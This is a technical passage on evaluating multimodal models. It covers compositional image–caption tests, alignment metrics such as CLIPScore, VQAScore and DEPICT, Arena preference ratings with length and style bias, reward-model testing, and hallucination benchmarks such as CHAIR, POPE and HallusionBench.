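*NaturalBench* (2024) applies this principle to ordinary questions by pairing images that require different answers to the same question. The benefit depends on how evaluators score the answers. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026) notes that NaturalBench's default accuracy scores each yes/no question separately, so it still rewards a model that always says "yes", as plain accuracy on MME does.

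### Test-time matching

*Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) argues that the group score makes models look worse than they are. It proposes the matching rule from the table above, which compares the total score for the correct pairing of images and captions with the total for the other pairing. Each image and each caption appears once in each total, so a model's constant preference for one image or caption cancels out.

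Changing the rule greatly raises scores. Zhu and colleagues also developed a training method, test-time matching, that raises them further. Their results on Winoground were as follows:

| Model | Group score | Matching rule | After test-time matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 16.7% | 50% | – |
| CLIP-B16 | 7.3% | 60.0% | 65.4% |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.3% | 67.0% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.8% | 91.4% | – |

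Test-time matching trains a model on the test items without showing it the correct answers. For every item, the model first chooses the pairing with the higher total score. The researchers keep the 15% to 30% of items where the two pairings' totals differ most, and train the model as if its choices there were correct. They then repeat the process, lowering the required difference each time, until the training covers more than 90% of the items.

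The matching rule does reveal some hidden ability. SigLIP's group score of 10.3% suggests no ability to distinguish arrangements, but its 67% under the matching rule is clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. A model would score 67% if it matched 34 items in 100 reliably and guessed on the other 66, getting half of those right. Most of the rise from 10% to 67% therefore comes from the higher chance level.

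Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 is the first model to surpass people on Winoground, scoring 91.4% against 85.5%. But the human figure is a group score, while GPT-4.1's uses the newer matching rule. Any item that passes the group score also passes the matching rule, so people would score at least 85.5% under the matching rule and probably more. Correcting each figure for its own chance level puts both GPT-4.1 and people at about 83%. This correction is rough, but it shows that the comparison doesn't establish a lead for GPT-4.1.

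Zhu and colleagues reply that a model that succeeds under the matching rule can also succeed under the group score if it trains on the pairings it chose. This is true, but the result then applies to a model that has adapted to the test, and a buyer would normally use the original model.

The matching rule also supplies information that users rarely have, namely which two images and two captions belong together and that each caption fits exactly one image. Someone who asks whether a caption describes a single picture, for example, has no second pair to compare. When Zhu and colleagues removed the groups and made SigLIP-B16 match all of Winoground's images and captions at once, it got 44.4% right. This task is much harder, but it is closer to a photo search, in which a system ranks many images for one caption.

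The group score should therefore remain the main result, reported with the matching score to help explain failures. If a model has a low group score but a high matching score, it can detect the difference in arrangement, but its bias toward particular images or captions outweighs that difference. If both scores are low, the model probably can't detect the difference.

### Testing models that write answers

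Models that generate text don't normally output a similarity score. One solution is to ask the model whether an image matches a given caption and use the probability of the answer "Yes" as s(C,I). The four inequalities and their chance levels then stay the same. Zhu and colleagues obtained GPT-4.1's scores this way. They could not use GPT-5 because, in September 2025, users could not access these probabilities for it.

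Another method is to measure the probability the model assigns to each caption given the image. This works reasonably well for comparing two captions for one image, but badly for comparing two images for one caption, because some images make any caption more probable. On 200 items from CompoSET, Delisle and Perona's benchmark, Qwen2-VL had a text score of 36.5% and an image score of 0.5%. The image score is low mostly because of this flaw in the method.

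The third method needs no probabilities. The tester shows the model one image with two captions and asks which caption fits, then does the same for the other image. The tester also shows each caption with both images and asks which image fits. Delisle and Perona found a strong position bias in these answers. When the task was to choose an image, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76.5% if the correct one came first and 30.0% if it came second. They therefore asked every question in both orders and averaged the results.

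This method has a different chance level from similarity scoring. A model that guesses on four separate questions, each with a 1/2 chance of being right, gets all of them right (1/2)⁴ = 6.25% of the time. A group score of 12% is therefore below chance for a model that outputs similarity scores, but about twice the chance level for one that makes four separate choices. Group scores from the two methods should not be ranked together.

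### Whether the failures of 2022 persist

Delisle and Perona tested 22 models that output similarity scores, including some much newer than those in the original study. Even the best scored only 15.2% on Winoground, below the chance level of 16.7%. Image search systems depend on these models because they can convert millions of images into lists of numbers in advance, whereas an answer-writing model has to process each comparison separately.

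CompoSET also makes models' errors easier to diagnose. The two images in a typical Winoground item differ in almost every pixel, so a model might succeed or fail because of differences unrelated to the captions. Delisle and Perona generated 80 scenes and used an image generator to make one small change at a time, producing 1,776 pairs of images that differ in only 8% of their pixels on average. All 22 models scored below chance, between 4.4% and 13.9%.

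The most informative comparison is between changing one object's color and swapping the colors of two objects. If an object changes from red to blue, a model can solve the task by noticing whether anything is blue, but a swap requires it to know which object has which color. Group scores on the single-object changes ranged from 17.2% to 52.4%, but 21 of the 22 models scored 5.8% or less on the swaps. The models can often detect a color but rarely connect it with the right object, much as Yuksekgonul and colleagues found in 2022.

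Delisle and Perona conclude from the very low swap scores that the models systematically prefer the wrong arrangement. A constant preference for one image or caption could produce the same scores, especially when the images are nearly identical. The matching rule would help decide between these explanations.

Answer-writing models have improved much more. GPT-4.1 reached a group score of 69.8% on Winoground, far above any score from 2022. It also reached 91.1% on ColorSwap, a similar test in which the captions swap colors. GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 probably do better on both.

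Harder tests still show large gaps. On the 200 CompoSET items, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a group score of 42.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 12.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.0%. With so few items, Sonnet's true score could be about seven points higher or lower. Sonnet chose the right caption for both images on 71.5% of items but the right image for both captions on only 47.0%, so it may have had more trouble comparing two similar images than understanding the captions. One of the two researchers checked every item alone, and nobody has measured how often other people would agree with the answers.

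*What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) tests whether models can connect attributes with the right objects in scenes with many objects, often of the same kind. People scored near the maximum. On real images, the best model, GPT-5, scored 52.8%. Two Gemini 3 models scored above 70% on synthetic images but only about 46% on real ones, so success on synthetic images may not carry over.

Models that output similarity scores therefore still fail in the ways they did in 2022. Models that write answers now make these mistakes much less often on simple pictures, but the ones tested still made them often on crowded or nearly identical pictures. None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

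Someone who needs up-to-date results can build a small test from their own material. For a model that reads delivery forms, each item could be two forms that differ only in who sent the goods and who received them, with a caption for each. The tester would ask all four questions in both orders and give a point only when every answer is right. With 100 items, the standard error is at most five percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a model that usually gets the arrangement right from one that often doesn't.

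## Measuring multimodal alignment

Multimodal alignment covers both how well a text matches an image (cross-modal alignment) and how well a model's answers match what people want (preference alignment), and the two need separate tests. The best automatic measures of cross-modal alignment now rank image–text pairs much as people do, though some still fail on word order or negation. Preference ratings show which answers people choose, but length and style affect those choices, and a high rating doesn't mean the answers are correct.

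### CLIPScore

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed a way to score a caption without asking people or comparing it with other captions. It takes the lists of numbers that CLIP produces for the image and the caption and calculates their cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Here c is the caption's list and v is the image's. The real lists have 512 numbers each, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose v = (1, 2, 2) and c = (2, −1, 1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 2 − 2 + 2 = 2. As vectors, the lists have lengths 3 and √6, or about 2.45, so the cosine is 2/(3 × 2.45) = 0.27 and the CLIPScore is 0.68. A negative cosine would score zero.

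Hessel and colleagues multiplied the cosine by 2.5 because the values they observed ran from about 0 to 0.4, and the scaling stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1. A score of 0.68 therefore doesn't mean that 68% of the caption is right. The usual range also depends on the kind of image. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) notes that a CLIPScore of 0.3 is low for a realistic image but high for pixel art.

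CLIPScore often misses word order, and Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) studied where this information gets lost in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. On three sets of computer-generated scenes, CLIP chose between a correct caption and one with swapped attributes, such as "orange square and blue triangle" and "blue square and orange triangle". It was right 50% to 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to name an object's attribute from either the image embedding or the caption embedding alone. The classifiers were right at least 95% of the time, even for combinations they had not seen in training.

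Each list therefore records which color belongs to which object, but the two lists do so in ways that the cosine can't compare. A simple mathematical transformation of the caption's list improved the matching without retraining CLIP. Standard CLIPScore doesn't include this transformation.

### VQAScore

*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) replaced the comparison of lists with a yes-or-no question. For the caption "The moon is over the cow", a multimodal model receives the image and is asked whether it shows what the caption describes. VQAScore is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes". If it assigns 0.82 to "Yes", 0.15 to "No" and 0.03 to everything else, the score is 0.82. For the same image and the caption "The cow is over the moon", the model might assign only 0.30 to "Yes".

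The model processes the caption as a sentence together with the image, so word order can change the answer. With a scoring model that Lin and colleagues trained, VQAScore reached a group score of 46.0% on Winoground, compared with 7.8% for CLIPScore.

VQAScore inherits the weaknesses of whichever model does the scoring. With two other models, the group score was only 28.5% and 29.8%. One of these, LLaVA-1.5, also tended to answer "yes" incorrectly. When Lin and colleagues gave it short questions generated from Winoground captions, it answered "yes" to 80% of those whose correct answer was "no". Using the probability of "yes" instead of the answer alone helps, because a model may assign 0.95 to a correct caption and 0.85 to a wrong one. This ranks the captions correctly, but a threshold of 0.8 would still accept both.

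Neither CLIPScore nor VQAScore is a good test of factual knowledge. *KnowVis* (2026) tested whether generated images were factually correct, for instance in science. Neither score's correlation with human judgments was above 0.25 in any of three areas of knowledge.

### Splitting a caption into questions

A single score doesn't show which part of a caption is wrong. In question-based scoring, a language model turns the caption into short questions, a multimodal model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of answers that match the expected ones. Cho and colleagues use the caption "a blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors", which could give five questions:

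- Is there a motorcycle?
- Is the motorcycle blue?
- Are there doors?
- Is the paint on the doors chipped?
- Is the motorcycle parked by the doors?

If the motorcycle is red and everything else is right, the score is 4/5 = 0.8, and the failed question identifies the error. Cho and colleagues require each question to cover one fact, forbid duplicates, and skip any question that depends on a failed one. Without the last rule, a model may answer that there is no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle is blue.

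Splitting a sentence into questions can also destroy its meaning. Lin and colleagues found that, for "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", Cho and colleagues' method generated the question "is the someone talking angrily?" With the same scoring model, that method had a Winoground group score of 9.8%, compared with 46.0% for VQAScore.

Negation causes a different problem for question-based methods. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the assumption that the right answer is always "yes". The caption "a kitchen with no people" may produce the question "Are there people?", and a correct image then loses credit because the answer is "no". On a four-option test that includes negated captions, two question-based methods scored 19.1% and 34.7%, where chance is 25%.

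In DEPICT, the model answers each question twice, once from the image and once from the caption alone. The score for the question is the probability that the two answers agree. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 from the image of the kitchen and 0.02 from the caption, and "no" the remaining probability in each case. The agreement is 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.93, whereas the old rule would have given 0.05. Replacing the old rule with this score raised accuracy from 19.1% to 88.3% on the same questions. But the same model gives both answers, so they can agree because they share a false assumption.

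### Agreement with human ratings

Ramos and colleagues compared these methods on three sets of generated images that people had rated for how well each image matched its prompt. The table gives each method's rank correlation with the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The full DEPICT score averages the question-based score with a VQAScore.

| Method | Scoring model | GenAI-Bench (9,600 pairs) | TIFA160 (800 pairs) | RichHF (955 pairs) |
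|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Cho and colleagues' questions | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Cho and colleagues' questions | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| VQAScore | Lin and colleagues' model | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| VQAScore | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| VQAScore | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| DEPICT | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

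Changing the model behind VQAScore can matter more than changing the method, so evaluators should name the scoring model and never compare VQAScores from different models. DEPICT's lead over the next-best method is statistically clear only on GenAI-Bench.

These results come from images made to fit a prompt, but evaluators of multimodal models usually have to score captions written for an image. CLIPScore has a better record on that task. On one set of photographs with expert ratings, Hessel and colleagues found that it agreed with people slightly better than the best earlier measures, which, unlike CLIPScore, needed several human-written captions for each image.

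Agreement with human ratings also varies with what the caption describes. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), the correlation between human ratings and TIFA, an early question-based method, ranged from 0.20 to 0.68 across eight categories, and no measure did well in all eight. The measures often disagree with each other too. *JoLT* (2026) compared nine of them on 200 prompts and found an average correlation of only 0.245. Anyone choosing a measure should therefore collect human ratings for a sample of their own material and check which measure agrees best with those ratings.

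### Scoring a long description with a rubric

The usual CLIP text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, so CLIPScore can't handle a long description. A yes/no question about the whole text is also of little use, because a description with 30 correct details and one wrong number is mostly, but not entirely, correct. A rubric solves this by listing specific facts for a grader to check.

*PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,718 such checks for 1,038 detailed images, including documents, charts and software screens. Three leading models each described every image, then reviewed and rewrote the descriptions until they agreed on one. The researchers discarded images when the models could not agree, and people verified the remaining descriptions, which averaged 770 words. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the three models, then wrote two lists of checks for each image. About four "must-right"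 checks per image cover essential facts, and about six "easy-wrong" checks cover details that other models had missed, invented or misread.

To test a model, a language model compares its description with each check and marks it true or false. The must-right checks act as a gate:

score = G × (easy-wrong checks passed ÷ all easy-wrong checks)

G is 1 if the description passes every must-right check and 0 otherwise. Suppose an image of an invoice has four must-right checks, including the total due, and six easy-wrong checks. A description that passes all the must-right checks and five of the easy-wrong ones scores 5/6, or 83%. A description that gets the total wrong but passes the other nine checks scores zero, although a plain average would give it 90%.

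Small error rates on single facts lead to a much higher failure rate at the gate. A model that gets each of four essential facts right 95% of the time, independently, gets all four right only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Wei and colleagues likewise found high accuracy on single facts but much lower rates of getting every essential fact right.

| Model | Overall | Natural scenes | Software screens |
|---|---|---|---|
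| Seed-2.0-Lite | 70.1% | 79.2% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.9% | 78.9% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 61.6% | 68.5% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 60.4% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2% | 57.8% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 23.9% | 7.0% |

Most of the 25 models did worse on software screens than on natural scenes, but GPT-5.4 had the highest score of all on screens. A buyer who needs a model to operate software should therefore look at the screen scores instead of the overall ranking.

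Description length was only weakly related to score, with a correlation close to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.17 for Kimi K2.6. Replacing the grader with GPT-5.5 raised scores by about six points but did not change the ranking of the three models tested.

Discarding images on which the three models disagreed probably removed some of the hardest ones. Those models came from the GPT, Gemini and Seed families. Gemini and Seed models took the top places, so the reference descriptions may favor the way those families describe things, although GPT models gained no obvious advantage. The formula also doesn't penalize an invented object unless one of the checks covers it.

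An evaluator can apply the same method to a few dozen images. The most important decision is which facts belong in the gate, since adding a trivial one can reduce a good description's score to zero. It is best to choose the facts before seeing any model's output, and to report the score with and without the gate.

### The same content as text and as an image

If a model aligns text and images well, it should give the same answer to a question in either form. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested this with questions given as text, as an image of the text, and as a mixture of the two. They first had each model transcribe the image and kept only the questions it read perfectly, so reading errors could not explain the differences in its answers.

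Their main measure is the share of questions a model answers the same way in all three formats. Among 15 models, it ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 54.3%. On one set of mathematics problems, Flash-Lite solved 79.4% when they were given as text but only 50.5% when they were given as images, even though it had transcribed every problem correctly.

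The measure counts a model as consistent even if it gives the same wrong answer in all three formats, so evaluators should report accuracy as well. A model that guesses at random among four options will also give the same answer all three times in 1/4 × 1/4 = 6.25% of cases, so DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny's low score may mostly reflect an inability to answer the questions.

Models may do better on text because they saw the text questions during training. To control for this, Van Sprang and colleagues wrote new systems of equations. Qwen2.5-VL-32B still scored higher on text (87.2%) than on images (75.2%), but Flash-Lite did better on images, with 49.3% compared with 42.7% on text. Text is usually the easier format, but not for every model and task. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) also found that most models lost accuracy when text appeared as an image.

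*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaces words in test questions with pictures of what they mean, such as a photograph of playing cards for the word "cards". All 42 models scored lower on the 1,516 questions with pictures, by 4.2 to 47.4 percentage points. The average drop was 10.1 points for reasoning models and 25.5 for the others.

Extra blank images changed accuracy by no more than one point, and pictures of the written words caused a much smaller drop than pictures of objects. Most of the loss therefore came from failing to recognize what the pictures meant. Some of the loss may be due to unclear pictures, because two people identified the intended concept only 92% and 89% of the time. A typical question has four or five pictures, so a person who identifies about 90% of pictures correctly would get at least one wrong in more than a third of such questions, though the surrounding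 words would often help.

### Ratings from paired votes

Preference alignment can't be scored against an answer key, so evaluators usually ask people which of two answers they prefer. The best-known ratings come from Arena, the website where Chou and colleagues collected their dataset of conversations and votes.

The ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a single number for its strength. On a scale borrowed from chess, the predicted chance that model A beats model B is:

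P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B)/400))

In March 2026, Arena (2026) had 694,202 votes on 102 models that accept images. The leader had a rating of 1288 and the eighth-placed model 1249. With this 39-point gap, the leader's predicted chance of beating the eighth-placed model is 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%. The leader was only 14 points ahead of the fourth-placed model, and each rating had a margin of error of eight points, so the order of the top four was uncertain.

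The rating gap can also be calculated from the votes. If model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B and there are no other models, the best-fitting gap is 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 points. With many models, the software finds the set of ratings that best predicts all the votes.

Chou and colleagues compared the votes of ordinary visitors with those of doctoral students. Leaving out ties, visitors and students chose the same answer 72% of the time, nearly as often as students agreed with each other (77%). Both groups were stating a preference, so their agreement doesn't show that either group checked the facts.

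### Style and length

Chou and colleagues measured the effect of style by adding terms for length, formatting and the number of named things to the Bradley–Terry model. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.46 for captions, 0.36 for creative writing and 0.17 for identifying things or people. If two models are equally strong, a one-unit difference in normalized length raises the longer caption's chance of winning from 50% to 61% (1/(1 + e^(−0.46))), but raises the longer identification's chance to only 54%.

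With these terms included, the ratings estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. This correction is useful but can go too far, because it also discounts longer captions that win by containing more correct details. Both the raw and adjusted ratings are therefore worth checking. A model whose rating drops sharply after adjustment probably ranked as high as it did partly because of style.

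Arena uses the same method for other biases. A May entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a new source of votes, in which some ordinary chats with one model turn into comparisons between two. These votes favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to its ratings, including its image ratings.

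Statistical corrections can't stop a developer from entering a special model. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena changed its rules and added the publicly released version. Buyers should check that the rated version is the one they can use.

### Testing reward models

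Developers can't ask people to vote on every answer during training, so they often use a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. Benchmarks such as VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench test these predictions. Each item has an image, a question and two answers, one better than the other. The reward model scores both answers, and its accuracy is the share of items where the better answer gets the higher score, which would be 50% by chance.

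Overall accuracy can hide a reward model's preference for longer answers. Suppose the better answer is longer in 600 of 1,000 items, and a reward model is right on 540 of those but only 160 of the other 400. Its overall accuracy is 70%, but its accuracy is only 40%, worse than chance, on the items where the shorter answer is better. Evaluators should report accuracy for the two groups separately. They should also repeat the test without the images, because a reward model may ignore the images as much as the judges tested by Zou and colleagues did.

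The highest score a reward model can achieve depends on where the labels come from. If each label is one person's vote, an accuracy of about 75% may be as good as a person's, since the students in Chou and colleagues' study agreed with each other only 77% of the time. If the worse answer contains a planted factual error, a good reward model should come much closer to 100%.

Mistakes matter more in a reward model than in an ordinary grader, because training makes the rewarded behavior more common. Shih and colleagues suggest using their judge's scores as rewards. Based on its scores, the judge may favor models from its own family. If it does, training would teach other models to imitate that family's style.

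Training a metric on human preferences also doesn't guarantee that it measures cross-modal alignment well. In Ramos and colleagues' comparison on GenAI-Bench, ImageReward and PickScore, both trained on people's preferences among generated images, had correlations of only 0.34 and 0.35 with human ratings of how well images matched their prompts, compared with 0.55 to 0.70 for VQAScore.

### Preference and accuracy

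Models that people prefer are often more accurate too. Wei and colleagues found that PerceptionRubrics ranked five models in the same order as Arena's ratings. But the sample was very small and the models differed widely in quality, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, so this is weak evidence that the two rankings would agree on models whose ratings are close.

Voters can reward accuracy only when they notice errors. Suppose model B misreads the total on ten more invoices per 100 than model A, but writes in a more pleasant style, so voters who notice no error choose B 60% of the time. If voters check the total on only one invoice in five, they catch two of the ten extra errors and choose A both times. B still wins about 59 of 100 votes (0.6 × 98), which puts it more than 60 rating points ahead of the more accurate model.

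A high rating therefore can't replace a test with known answers. For invoices, the evaluator should first score each model's totals against the originals, set a minimum accuracy, and use preference votes only to choose among the models that reach it.

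## Measuring trustworthiness

Trustworthiness usually includes truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy. Researchers have usable measures for all five, but a model can do well on most of them by doing less. A model that writes very short captions invents few objects, a model that refuses every request never helps with harmful ones, and a model that can't read a letter never reveals its contents. Researchers therefore need to pair each trustworthiness score with a measure of how useful the model is.

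### Counting invented objects

Researchers have measured hallucination in image captions since 2018, when Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, proposed CHAIR. It compares the objects named in a caption with a list of the objects in the picture, and gives two ratios:

CHAIR per object = invented objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIR per caption = captions with an invented object ÷ all captions

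One model captioned a picture of a woman on the phone "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." The caption names three objects, but there is no bench, so the share of named objects that are invented is 1/3. The share of captions with an invented object is 1/1, because this is the only caption. Another model wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone" and scored zero on both measures. CIDEr, a standard measure that compares captions with human-written ones, gave the caption with the bench the higher score, 0.87 compared with 0.54. Training a model to raise its CIDEr score often made hallucination worse. For a model called TopDown, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

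CHAIR checks only for the 80 kinds of object labeled in the COCO photograph collection. A script matches synonyms, such as "player" and "person", and doesn't count a hot dog as a dog. Wrong colors, wrong positions and invented objects outside the list don't affect a model's score.

A model's CHAIR score also depends on how much it writes. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested five models with two prompts, one for "a short caption" and then one for "a brief description". With the second prompt, mPLUG-Owl's captions nearly tripled in length, and the share of captions with an invented object rose from 25.4% to 76.8%. InstructBLIP wrote the shortest captions and stayed below 4% with both prompts. CHAIR scores are therefore comparable only if every model had the same prompt and length limit. Researchers still use CHAIR, now usually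 on longer texts. For example, *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks for a detailed description and allows up to 512 tokens.

### Questions about absent objects

Li and colleagues designed POPE to avoid the effects of prompt and length. It asks yes/no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" Each of its 500 images comes with six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects come from one of three sources:

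- **Random:** any object that isn't in the picture.
- **Popular:** the objects that are most common in the whole collection.
- **Adversarial:** the objects that most often appear together with those in the picture, such as a chair when the picture shows a dining table.

InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 88.7% with random objects to 81.4% with popular ones and 74.4% with adversarial ones. In all three versions, it recognized about 93% to 94% of the objects that were present, so the fall came from accepting absent objects that would have suited the scene. The model was partly guessing from which objects usually appear together.

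The choice of metric matters. Each version of POPE has 3,000 questions, and the correct answer is "yes" for half of them, so a model that always says "yes" would get 50% accuracy but 100% recall on the "yes" questions.

| Metric | Meaning | Model that always says "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all questions answered correctly | 1,500/3,000 = 50% |
| Recall | Share of present objects the model reports | 1,500/1,500 = 100% |
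| Precision | Share of "yes" answers that are correct | 1,500/3,000 = 50% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5 = 67% |

MultiModal-GPT had exactly these scores on the popular and adversarial versions. Li and colleagues chose F1 as their main metric, but it rates such a model too highly. A model that answers 60% of each kind of question correctly can tell present objects from absent ones at least some of the time, yet its F1 is only 60%. Readers of POPE results should look first at accuracy and the share of "yes" answers, both of which Li and colleagues report.

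A model's answers to yes/no questions could also differ from its free descriptions of a picture. Li and colleagues checked this for two models. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects it had labelled absent, and MiniGPT-4's mentioned 5 of 1,445. This is good evidence that answers and descriptions agree for models from 2023, but they may not agree for models trained on such questions. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a model on about 160,000 yes/no questions about objects before testing it on POPE. Higher accuracy after this training may partly come from practice with the format, so it is weak evidence that the model would mention fewer absent objects in a long description.

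### Coverage, attributes and edited images

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) labeled the visible objects in 1,004 images for *AMBER*. To measure what a description leaves out, they added coverage, the share of those objects that the model mentions. If a picture has ten labeled objects, a description that names four of them and adds one that isn't there has a CHAIR of 20% and a coverage of 40%. The description "a dog" has a perfect CHAIR of 0% but covers only 10%.

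GPT-4V's descriptions mentioned 67.1% of the objects in the images, and Qwen-VL's mentioned 49.4%. Only 4.6% of the objects GPT-4V mentioned were not in the images, compared with 5.5% for Qwen-VL. Yet 30.7% of GPT-4V's descriptions mentioned at least one such object, compared with 23.6% of Qwen-VL's, probably because a fuller description has more chances to include an error. Which model is better depends on whether a user needs a complete description or one without errors.

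AMBER also has yes/no questions, and it calculates precision and recall on those whose correct answer is "no". A model that always says "yes" therefore has a recall of zero. mPLUG-Owl said "yes" to nearly everything and had an F1 of 67% to 68% on POPE, but 18.9% on AMBER. A model that always says "no" would score well on these measures, so Wang and colleagues also calculate accuracy over all the questions.

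Some AMBER questions are about attributes such as color, number or action, and others are about whether two objects touch. Qwen-VL scored an F1 of 91.0% on object existence, 81.4% on attributes and 61.6% on contact. A model can therefore do well on POPE, which tests only object existence, and still make many false statements about objects that are in the image.

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is designed to show why a model hallucinates. Experts edited 181 images, usually so that the correct answer to a question changed. One edit swaps Delaware and Arizona on a map of the United States. If a model still answers that Delaware is farther north, it is probably relying on memory. The benchmark classes this error as a language hallucination, and a misreading of the image as a visual illusion. About 22% of GPT-4V's failures were language hallucinations, 46% were visual illusions,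 and the rest were mixed or uncertain.

These percentages make the split look clearer than it is, because the rules often count an uncertain answer to an image question as a visual illusion. If the question is which of two lines is longer, an answer of "I can't tell" then falls into the same category as a confident wrong answer.

Edited images also make lucky guesses less useful. GPT-4V answered 67.6% of all questions correctly, but only 31.4% correctly for every version of the image. Random answers scored 15.6% on this stricter measure. LLaVA-1.5's share of "yes" answers was 27 percentage points too high, while InstructBLIP's was 13 points too low. These models are all obsolete, but the method still works for new ones.

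### Hallucination inside the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they can reach a correct answer from an invented observation. *MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested the reasoning of 14 models on 1,340 questions from eight existing benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the steps needed to answer each question, about four on average, and people corrected them. Qwen3-32B then compared the models' reasoning with these reference steps.

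Qwen3-VL-235B answered the most image questions correctly (70.6%). Its reasoning included 58.3% of the necessary steps, but only 23.4% of the steps it wrote matched a reference step. The unmatched steps may still be true, because a true but unnecessary step also counts as a mismatch. All 14 models scored between 90 and 96 out of 100 on a separate measure of freedom from hallucination.

Huang and colleagues found hallucinations in the reasoning behind fewer than 15% of correct answers and more than 30% of wrong ones. Hallucinations behind correct answers matter when people use the explanation too. For example, an insurance assessor may get the right decision about a damaged car along with a description of a dent that isn't there. Perception errors were the most common kind but were only weakly associated with wrong answers, while reasoning errors were more strongly associated with them. Longer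 reasoning contained slightly more hallucinations, but the correlation was below 0.25 for every model examined.

The comparison between models is less reliable. GPT-5, o3 and the two Gemini models don't expose their reasoning, so Huang and colleagues prompted them to write out their steps in the final answer. Between 33% and 40% of these steps matched the reference, compared with 17% to 26% for the models whose actual reasoning was visible. But an explanation written for the reader may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the reference steps, also matched them best. The reference contains errors too, since the quality check allowed almost 30% of the sampled annotations to fail. The judge also has no access to the images, so it can't confirm a true observation that the reference omits.

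### Three wider suites

Three suites test hallucination together with other aspects of trustworthiness. *MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests 21 models on 32 tasks that cover all five properties of trustworthiness. *VHELM* (2024) sorts 21 existing datasets into nine aspects, three of which are ordinary abilities, and reports results for 22 models. *MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests both models that read images and models that generate them.

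| | VHELM | MultiTrust | MMDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | POPE, under visual perception | Part of truthfulness | A category of its own |
| Robustness | Typing errors, sketches, misleading questions | Unusual styles and sensors; deliberately altered inputs | Unusual inputs and deliberately altered ones, scored separately |
| Safety | Refusing harmful requests; recognizing toxic content | Toxic output; resistance to misuse | Refusals and the harmfulness of the output |
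| Fairness | Equal answers and equal accuracy across groups | Stereotypes and preferences | Groups, individuals and overcorrection |
| Privacy | None | Recognizing private facts and protecting them | Memorized training data, personal attributes, locations |

MultiTrust separates two effects of adding images to a language model. Some risks come from the image itself, which may be misleading or violent, or contain personal data. In other cases the task needs only text, but adding an image changes the model's answer. To measure this second effect, Zhang and colleagues gave models the same text alone, with irrelevant images (random noise, blocks of color or ordinary photographs), and with relevant ones.

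Adding images had a large effect on privacy. One task gave models private details and asked for them later in the same conversation. LLaVA-NeXT refused 51.0% of the requests with text alone, 25.7% with an irrelevant image and 1.5% with a relevant one. For a version of MiniGPT-4, the rates were 100%, 66.8% and 24.0%. A developer who tested only with text would have greatly overestimated how well these models protected private details.

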